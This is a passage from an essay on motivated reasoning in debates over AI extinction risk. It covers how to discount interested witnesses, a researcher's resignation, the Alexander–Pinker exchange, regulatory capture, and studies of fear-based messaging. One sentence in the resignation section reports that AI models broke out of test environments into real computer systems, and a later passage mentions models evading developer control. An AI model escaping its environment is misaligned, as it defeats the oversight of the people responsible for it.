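| Status | Reporters call people who predict disaster | Colleagues respect people who keep their heads |
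| Loyalty | Their friends are worried | Their friends think the worriers are cranks |
| Peace of mind | A cause gives them something to do about their fear | There is nothing to fear |

A motive gives no reason to doubt a statement if it would explain the opposite statement equally well. For example, a cynic can say that the head of an AI company is advertising the technology when he warns about it and protecting it when he reassures people. A claim about motives is useful only if it predicts something that might not happen, such as warnings growing louder before a company sells shares, or researchers becoming less worried after they join an AI company.

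The size of a motive also doesn't reliably predict the size of the bias. The tournament debaters shifted their beliefs towards the side they were assigned by lot, even though they had almost nothing at stake.

### How far to discount a witness

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then a group warns her about it. She believes the group would give this warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such dangers, 100 are real, and the group warns about 90 of them. It also warns about 90 of the 900 that are not real. Half of its warnings are correct, so her estimate should rise from 10% to 50%.

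She then learns that the group's income depends on people being alarmed, and decides that it would warn 60% of the time even if there were no danger. The group still gives 90 correct warnings, but it now also gives 540 false ones. Only 90 of its 630 warnings are correct, so her estimate should rise to about 14%.

The group's motive has removed most of the warning's value as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below her initial estimate of 10%. Even if the group were equally likely to warn whether or not a danger was real, her estimate would stay at 10%. It should fall below that only if the group were more likely to warn when a danger was imaginary than when it was real, which a wish for money or attention would not normally cause. Learning that a campaigner is paid to raise alarms therefore does not justify concluding that the danger is imaginary.

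The same method works for other witnesses, including those who say nothing.

| Witness | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Warns regardless | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6% |

An engineer who speaks against his employer's interests is therefore worth listening to, while an employer's silence is little evidence of safety. The percentages are illustrative, and in a real dispute people would disagree about them. They would disagree most about how often a group would warn if there were no danger, because nobody can observe that.

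Warnings from several groups that gain from alarm can still be good evidence together. If five such groups each reached their conclusion separately, their warnings would raise the estimate from 10% to 46%. If four of them had only repeated the first, the estimate would rise only to 14%.

A group's motives matter much less when it publishes an argument that outsiders can check than when it asks people to take its word, because a calculation is right or wrong whoever paid for it. Motives can still affect which calculations the group publishes. But most people hear about AI risk only as a percentage and the job title of the person who gave it, so they have to decide whose word to take.

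### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon seems to have lost financially by giving his warning, since he left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and said that his fears were not a "marketing stunt". Both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, which probably made the public more willing to believe him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

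*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its marketing department probably would not have approved that reply.

A resignation that involves personal sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere. It is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, partly because AI companies employ so many people. Suppose they have 4,000 researchers between them, and each has a one in 2,000 chance each year of resigning with an alarming public statement even if AI is harmless. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year would then be 86%. To learn much from these resignations, an outsider would need to know how many there had been and how many people had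 left the same companies unworried.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball found it odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher had set off such a panic. He complained that journalists rarely asked where the claims came from and assumed that people who build AI must know best. This is a fair objection, and it has nothing to do with motives. A researcher can know a lot about training a model without having any special insight into whether governments would notice a dangerous one in time.

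### Extinction as a sales pitch

Coxon's denial did not persuade everyone. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so they need investors to believe that they have the most powerful technology in history. Warning that a technology could kill everyone makes it sound very powerful, and a machine that could do that could surely also do routine office work.

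Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, says that warnings by Coxon and others are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". That qualifier makes his argument easier to defend, but it also limits the argument to the effect of the warnings, not why people give them. A fire inspector's report may help a company sell sprinklers, but that is no reason to doubt the inspector. A warning would count for less only if the prospect of sales made people more likely to give it when there was no danger.

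Serazio also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people start businesses. Companies have run advertisements in which AI organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, some company would presumably have used it in a commercial. Perhaps the fear appeals only to investors, who want to own something powerful even if customers prefer something friendly. One could test this by checking whether companies raise money more easily after their leaders give frightening interviews.

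Ball offers a different theory. He thinks Silicon Valley took advantage of old stories about intelligent machines, and of the public's awe of clever men, to make its products seem beyond ordinary understanding, and did this so well that it now believes the myth itself. This is plausible, since people who argue for a position often come to believe it. But Ball also mentions earlier warnings by Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Yudkowsky, none of whom was selling an AI model. The industry may have spread the story, but it did not invent it, and some people seem to have entered the industry because they already believed it.

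Ball also says the real answer to the warnings concerns their framing, not their probabilities. A better framing might well improve the public debate, but it would not show whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.1%.

### Was it a corporate plot?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, gives the fullest reply to the marketing theory. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

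For the first argument, he cites a 2024 survey of mostly academic AI researchers, over half of whom put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and became prominent campaigners in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in OpenAI shares when he left the company in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

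This is strong evidence against deceit, because people with no shares to sell gain nothing by lying to raise the price. It is weaker evidence against bias. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that he believed what he said, but someone who has risked $2 million for a belief has a new reason to keep it. Some of Alexander's witnesses had influenced one another. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level, had written a paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Kokotajlo wrote AI 2027 with Alexander. Hinton and Bengio are more useful witnesses, since they had long careers in AI before they raised the alarm.

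Alexander's second argument relies mostly on Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger. The record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

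Amodei believed in the danger before he had a company to profit from, so a wish for profit can't explain how he came to believe in it. He also formed the belief before he took the job. The lawsuit experiment suggests that this order leaves less room for bias, since people who knew their side first disagreed more. But a person can form a belief honestly and later keep it because it has become useful. In 2017 Amodei feared a race, and he now runs one of the companies in it. His history is good evidence that he believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence that he is impartial about whether his own company should build the technology.

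The same test should apply to people who aren't worried. Alexander mentions in brackets that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't concerned. The reader can guess what the price is doing there. Yet LeCun was playing down the danger for years before he ran that company. (He worked for Meta for most of that time, so the test doesn't entirely clear him either.)

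The third argument is right that the warnings have caused the companies trouble. Sanders's proposed bill would stop much of their work, and Serazio describes AI as a deeply unpopular technology. If the warnings were a plot, it was a bad one. But companies sometimes adopt bad plans, and a strategy that harms the whole industry could still help the one firm with a reputation for caution. The argument also doesn't rule out sincere bias, because someone who honestly overestimates a danger isn't following a strategy.

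Deliberate fraud is therefore a poor explanation for most of the warnings. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) suggests a better one for the companies' leaders. Cowen, an economist, thinks that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk each sincerely believe the world will be safer if their own company wins, and that none trusts the others with such powerful technology. In his view, they worry about safety but worry more about losing. Their selfish and altruistic motives favor the same actions, so none of them has to notice which motive is guiding him.

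Cowen says to watch spending on computing power, which continues to rise despite talk of a pause. The increase shows that the companies have not acted on any wish to stop. It can't show how much danger their leaders see, because they would keep buying chips whether they thought AI was harmless or thought it was deadly in a rival's hands.

### Who would gain from regulation?

Critics also accuse companies of warning of disaster to get laws that favour them. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when a regulator ends up serving the industry it should control. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the term is too mild here, because big business originated the regulations. A strict rule can help a large company by hurting its smaller rivals more. If a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue can easily pay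 it, while a start-up with $5 million will have to close.

In October 2026 Anthropic was reportedly offering members of Congress a draft bill on AI safety. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) describes the bill as a response to fears that the company's own staff and leaders had stirred up, and calls it "a bad joke". Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

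A power that the government could use so rarely would do little to keep rivals out of the market, but the bill might still serve Anthropic by heading off a stricter law. These are two theories of how a company could profit from fear. The first predicts burdensome rules that only large firms can afford, while the second predicts weak rules that hardly affect anyone. A critic who accepts both can treat any bill as proof of self-interest, so we can ask critics beforehand what kind of bill would change their minds.

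*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps how AI companies try to influence governments and describes the problem as an emergency. But the most common arguments it found in defence of capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest is at stake, which are all arguments for leaving companies alone. This suggests that when companies want something from a government, they have usually asked for fewer rules. The study appeared in May, before the autumn's warnings and Anthropic's bill, so it doesn't show that companies never use fear.

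An accusation of regulatory capture can itself be a lobbying tool. A company that wants no safety law can attack a proposed one by saying it would favor the company's biggest competitors, and people who distrust big companies may then help defeat the law.

### Motives for dismissing the danger

Something like this may have happened after Coxon resigned. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warned about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the political left. All nine became much more common just after the resignation.

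Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, to political groups it supports or to the White House. They included the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which pays for some of the political campaigning. Around the same time, President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Several of the accounts accused AI safety groups of running a campaign funded by rich backers, and Johnston replied that this "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

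His analysis shows who was loud, but not why most sceptics are sceptical, because he searched for accounts that pushed a particular message. Some of the busiest had no known link to the industry. A sudden increase in hostile posts also doesn't prove coordination, since Coxon's thread had 173 million views and would have provoked many people anyway. Discounting these critics has the same limit as discounting campaigners. If a reader learns that Andreessen Horowitz would call AI safe whether or not it was, she should ignore its reassurance and return to her earlier estimate of the risk, but she has no reason to raise that estimate.

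Less visible motives probably affect more people. A manager at an AI company may be counting on her shares to pay for a house and her daughter's education, and she would not want to conclude that her work might kill her and her daughter. A computer scientist who has spent 30 years trying to make machines useful may hear the warning as an insult to his life's work. Others may simply want to avoid worrying. The electric shock experiments suggest that such a wish could affect what they notice.

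### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that fears of AI wiping out humanity are far-fetched. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate, and the two then exchanged long open letters. A critic could easily accuse either man of motivated reasoning, because both would lose face by changing their minds. Pinker is famous for his optimism, and Alexander put his name to the best-known AI disaster scenario.

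Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate. He wrote that debates reward clever put-downs and reduce a complex question to two sides, and that bets should be about checkable predictions, not about who wins over an audience. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that this had not been the purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on a stage and watch him squirm.

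Alexander was angry about attacks on people's characters. He accused Pinker of making or sharing claims that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stood by his view that most of the extinction scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one where an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

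Pinker is right to distinguish calling a scenario preposterous from calling the people who believe it paranoid. Someone can answer the first charge by showing how the scenario might happen, but believers can't answer the second with evidence about AI, because it is a claim about their minds. It can make sense to ask why people believe something false, but only after showing that it is false. Alexander at least kept to that order in his letter, promising to answer Pinker's arguments before impugning his honour.

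Alexander's best evidence of bias came from Pinker's predictions rather than his motives. In a 2022 argument, Alexander thought larger models would overcome simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed they would not. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by the time of Alexander's letter an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Several errors in the same direction are a better sign of bias than any story about a person's reputation. However, Alexander chose which predictions to quote, and they concern what AI can do rather than whether it will kill anyone.

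In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) began his 23 November reply with the deadlier of AI 2027's two endings to show how extreme the forecast was. He fairly reported that its authors' median dates were later than 2027, but he too chose the material that best suited his case.

Alexander and Pinker also disagreed about what a stated probability means. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five and, at another time, at one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points".

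The phrase is funny and partly fair. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die. But a probability can still be checked in ways that a mood can't. One check is whether it fits a person's other beliefs. If someone sees an 80% chance that people will build superintelligence, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone if they do, he should put the chance of extinction by that route at 8%. If he says 25%, he has made a mistake that other people can point out. They could also ask him again after six months to see whether his answer has changed when the evidence has not.

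Pinker himself remarked that Alexander's figures make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison is a good way to show how large the figures are, but only if they mean something. His objection would also apply to low estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38% is given to two decimal places, but like Alexander's one in five, it isn't based on any past human extinctions.

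People who refuse to put a number on the risk still have to decide what to do about it, and their decisions imply a number. Suppose someone accepts that the $1 billion programme described at the start would remove a hundredth of the risk, but still calls it a waste of money. She is acting as if the chance of disaster were about one in a million or less.

A speaker's fear or calm is not evidence about AI itself. According to Robbins, both men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, but the public sees only "a frightened man and a calm man".

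### Why critics write careless critiques

A newcomer who compares the two sides will often find that the people who warn about AI have written more carefully. They have long reports that answer every common objection, while many of their critics have a sarcastic column or a thread of jokes. This difference doesn't show that the critics have no good arguments.

But the unconvinced students at the imaginary summer school went back to their own subjects, and this difference in motivation can affect the quality of critiques as well as their number. Imagine a chemist who reads a report on how an AI might build a lethal weapon and notices that the fourth step is impossible. Explaining why would take her three weeks of unpaid work, and nobody in her field would care, so she goes back to her own research. A columnist who finds AI safety researchers insufferable reads the same report and writes a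 rude 900-word column in an afternoon. Someone new to the subject then finds the column but never learns that the fourth step is impossible.

The "motivation gap" between people who warn of a danger and people who dismiss it would exist whether or not the danger was real, so the poor quality of many critiques is weak evidence for the danger. Assuming that the less motivated side must be correct would be just as wrong. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer cared much more about it than most people who were unconcerned, and the chemists were right.

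The gap also doesn't excuse every careless critique, since some people write them for fun and would not write better ones if somebody paid them. Not every cause has this gap, either. Once a warning threatens an industry's profits, the industry has a reason to pay for detailed replies, as fossil fuel companies did with climate change. Judging by the groups that Johnston identified, AI seems to have reached this stage, so the sceptical case may soon become much more polished without becoming more accurate.

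The motivation gap may also lead people inside a movement to listen only to friendly critics, who are polite and know the vocabulary. These critics tend to share most of the movement's assumptions, so an outsider's rude essay may contain an objection they would never think of. That objection is worth answering on its own, even if the rest of the essay is unpleasant.

Another remedy is to pay capable people with no strong interest in the subject to study it properly. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk did roughly this with its superforecasters, who remained sceptical.

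## What does apocalyptic framing do to its audience?

A warning of extinction affects the people who hear it, whatever the speaker's motives. Critics of apocalyptic framing say it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, wins people over too easily, and convinces them nothing can be done. In the decision rule, neglecting other problems adds to the cost of acting (C). A public that has given up will support fewer remedies, which reduces how much of the risk a campaign can remove (r).

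### Attention to present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which quotes the editorial, notes that the *Washington Post* ran a similar complaint a week later. The critics had in mind harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five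 about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

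| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a change that was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

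The headlines made an existential catastrophe seem more plausible, by about 7% of the length of the scale. Any effect they had on worry about present harms was mostly to increase it. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. If the fall was real, it may be because losing a job seems less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

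Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They also rated the two as having about the same impact, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps they hadn't really imagined that outcome, or perhaps a scale that stops at 10 left no room to show the difference.

These experiments measured opinions, and a person can worry about two things at once. Money, expert staff and parliamentary time are harder to share. Suppose a government has 30 engineers who check AI systems for bias, and ministers who have read about extinction move 10 of them to study that risk instead. The bias team loses a third of its staff, even if ministers and voters are as worried about bias as before. If the ministers hire 20 new engineers to study extinction risk, the bias team loses nobody. A survey of the public could not show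 which choice the ministers had made.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions as well as opinions. As they reconstruct it, the distraction argument is that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it diverts anything from addressing present harms.

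Researchers found little support for the argument that warnings of AI catastrophe attract investment and distract policymakers from current problems. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, dominated policy debates by playing dangers down. In California, the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

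Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for groups that work on it, had held steady or grown. This is weaker than it sounds, because both might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. They concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, for example, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. (One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.)

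Nobody has shown that the distraction happens on a large scale, or ruled it out for budgets and legislation. Both studies came before the autumn of 2026, when warnings of extinction reached a much larger audience.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

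Before and after the evening, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates how persuasive the evening was. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so one person could have moved it by 20 points if 44 others had already chosen a range above 60%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

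How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Heard before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level", by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

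The difference between newcomers' and experts' responses could mean that newcomers are easy to frighten and experts recognize the argument's flaws. It could also mean the argument is good, since people should change their minds when they first hear a good argument but not when they hear it again. Only ten people described themselves as experts, and two of them accounted for the fall in the group's average.

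It does look suspicious that none of the 15 newcomers moved down. As the search for cruxes showed, people who expect to change their minds in a particular direction should do so in advance. Newcomers who go to hear an advocate should therefore expect some strong arguments, and should move up only if the arguments are stronger than expected. Some of the 15 should have found the case weaker than they expected and moved down.

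The newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares took this rise as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But people swayed by a speaker's skill would also feel surer, and an hour is a short time to spend on a question on which well-informed forecasters' estimates have differed by a factor of more than 100.

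The audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The 89 people were also only about half of those who came, and anyone who found the talk silly may have skipped the second survey. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the general public would respond.

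Without a control group, it is also impossible to say how much of the change came from the arguments. People might have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour thinking about the subject, or because they knew which answer the speaker hoped for. A better study would send half of the volunteers, chosen at random, to hear a sceptic instead, and would question everyone again a month later. (Field's survey of experts did include random assignment, to one of four readings.)

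### Gloom without action

A written warning can also shift opinion within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic and other severe risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The results were inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI. The articles may have made people more pessimistic about AI in general without making them believe in any particular disaster.

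This was also only a before-and-after comparison, and the questions about testing were different the second time, so the loss of confidence is less certain than the shift to a darker view. The main experiment was stronger because it randomly assigned another 718 people to read neutral articles about AI with either human-like wording (models "think" and "make decisions") or mechanical wording. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions, which suggests that what an article claims about AI matters more than how human it makes AI sound.

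People who change their opinion don't necessarily act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out to find which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

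Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have known. They did not test either explanation. Because the method makes people rank the messages, the one ranked last might still move some of them. The method also records what people say would make them act, not what they do. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction is irresistible. Unlike most people, the Harvard audience had chosen to hear about it.

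Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and policy organisations, recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children to build support for measures against AI's risks in general. That may well work, but a campaigner who mainly fears extinction and talks about jobs because they poll better is also being selective, as Schneider's scientists were when they left out their doubts. Here the omission makes the message less frightening.

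### Expecting the end and giving up

The disarmament activists Benford studied felt less able to do anything about nuclear war when they dwelt on how terrible and how close it was. If the public reacts the same way, a frightening campaign could discourage the action it is meant to prompt.

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, developed a questionnaire about these beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, reports that 28.9% of them expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited for religious variety, so the national figure may differ.

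The questionnaire measured how near people thought the end was, whether humans would cause it, whether God or another supernatural force would, how much influence they personally had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological, which included AI. They said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton quotes the three extreme actions as spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

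People who thought the end was near considered the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. *Apocalypse now?*, a UC Irvine press release, reports the same of people who thought humans would cause the end. People who expected God to bring it about were less willing to support action, much like Wojcik's fatalists. Warnings about AI resemble the beliefs that went with more support for action, since they describe a disaster that humans would cause and could prevent.

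In this survey, the belief that time is short went with a willingness to do too much, which may be as dangerous as doing nothing. Someone who would accept martial law to stop a pandemic or a rogue AI has not become passive, but may have stopped considering the harm martial law would do.

The survey can't show that expecting the end changes how people respond to risks. People who already see danger everywhere may be more inclined to believe that the world is ending. Petrova reports that the patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, but other differences between people could still explain them. The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action. Perhaps these people supported it because they expect a better world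 afterwards and so have less to lose by overthrowing this one.

The survey also didn't expose anyone to a warning, so it shows how people with settled beliefs respond to risks rather than how a frightening message affects them. UC Irvine quotes Billet as saying that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. That may be true, but it needs evidence from experiments that test the effects of messages.

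### What frightening climate messages do

Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* that dire warnings can make people doubt global warming. On their theory, people who believe the world is fair and orderly find it hard to accept that it is heading for disaster, so they decide the disaster isn't real and become less willing to do anything about it.

In one experiment, 97 students at Berkeley read a news article about global warming that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions, such as new technology. The Association for Psychological Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire* reports that those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming. The same researchers' second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, had only 45 participants. Half unscrambled sentences saying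 that justice always prevails, a task meant to strengthen their belief in a fair world, and the other half unscrambled sentences saying that it often doesn't.

The effect of a dire message seems to depend largely on whether it offers a solution. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) summarises the original finding that, among people with a strong belief in a just world, a dire message increased scepticism if it offered no solution and reduced it if it did. But the original experiments were small, and psychologists still disagreed about the effect a decade later.

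In a much larger trial, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries and measured belief and action separately. One intervention presented frightening facts about climate change to stir up negative emotions.

| Outcome | What worked best | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making its effects feel closer to home | 2.3% |
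| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Stirring up negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting | Nothing | None |

Several interventions reduced the effort people put into the tree-planting task. Fatalism may not be the reason, since people who have just spent several minutes on one exercise may not feel like starting a chore. The frightening message was widely shared but did not increase tree planting, so a campaigner who judged it by shares would think it a great success.

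The effect on sharing could distort public discussion even if nobody believes frightening messages too readily. Suppose 50 of every 100 people who see a sober message share it, 60 of every 100 share a frightening one, and each person who shares reaches two new people. If 100 people see each message at first, then after ten rounds the sober one still reaches 100 new people a round, while the frightening one reaches about 620. The public would mostly see frightening messages, even if experts had written equal numbers of both kinds and exaggerated in neither.

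## How can a claim about catastrophe be checked for distortion?

A reader who sees mostly frightening messages can't judge a claim by how often it turns up or how sincerely people believe it. In AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, an anonymous AI safety researcher, asked what makes them most confident that bad arguments aren't fooling them, mentions having been well calibrated for most of their life, the accomplishments of others in the community, and the poor quality of the dismissals.

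Someone who was badly wrong could also point to a good forecasting record, accomplished friends who agree, and the lack of a good rebuttal. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. The friends may have taken their views from one another, and most people who could write a good rebuttal have no reason to bother. Checking the claim itself is more useful. The six checks below start with one that a reader can do in a minute and end with one that could take months.

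### Give the number before the stakes

One way to check a claim about catastrophe is to ask for the probability before anyone describes the harm, then ask whether it would change if the outcome were mild. For example, a campaigner might see a 10% chance that an engineered virus will escape from a laboratory within ten years and kill a billion people. If the virus caused only a week of sneezing, the doors, filters and technicians would be the same, so the chance of an escape should be about the same. If anything, it should be higher, since laboratories guard deadly viruses more carefully. A campaigner who thinks the deadly virus is more likely to escape has probably let the severity of the outcome raise the estimate.

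A stricter test is to compare a person's probability estimates for two outcomes when one includes the other. Any event that kills a billion people also kills at least a thousand, so the probability of at least a thousand deaths can't be lower than the probability of a billion. People who have thought only about the worst case sometimes give estimates that break this rule.

The orchard experiments showed that severity can raise an estimate, but they didn't test this remedy. The best support comes from forensic science. In 2006 Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match years earlier. They told the experts, falsely, that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. Only one expert stood by the original judgment. Some laboratories now have examiners record their conclusions before they learn about the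 rest of the case.

A researcher can't hide the stakes of human extinction from people who work on it, and anyone who knows the test can repeat the same number for both versions. Giving the two versions to different people gets around this. It also helps to ask separately for the figure a person believes and the figure they would plan around, because someone who fears an underestimate may otherwise give their planning figure when asked what they believe.

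### Consider the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one on each side. With no special instructions, people found the study they agreed with more convincing, and their views became more extreme. Telling another group to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference, much as bonuses for accuracy mostly failed in Engelmann's experiments. The bias largely disappeared in a third group, who had to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

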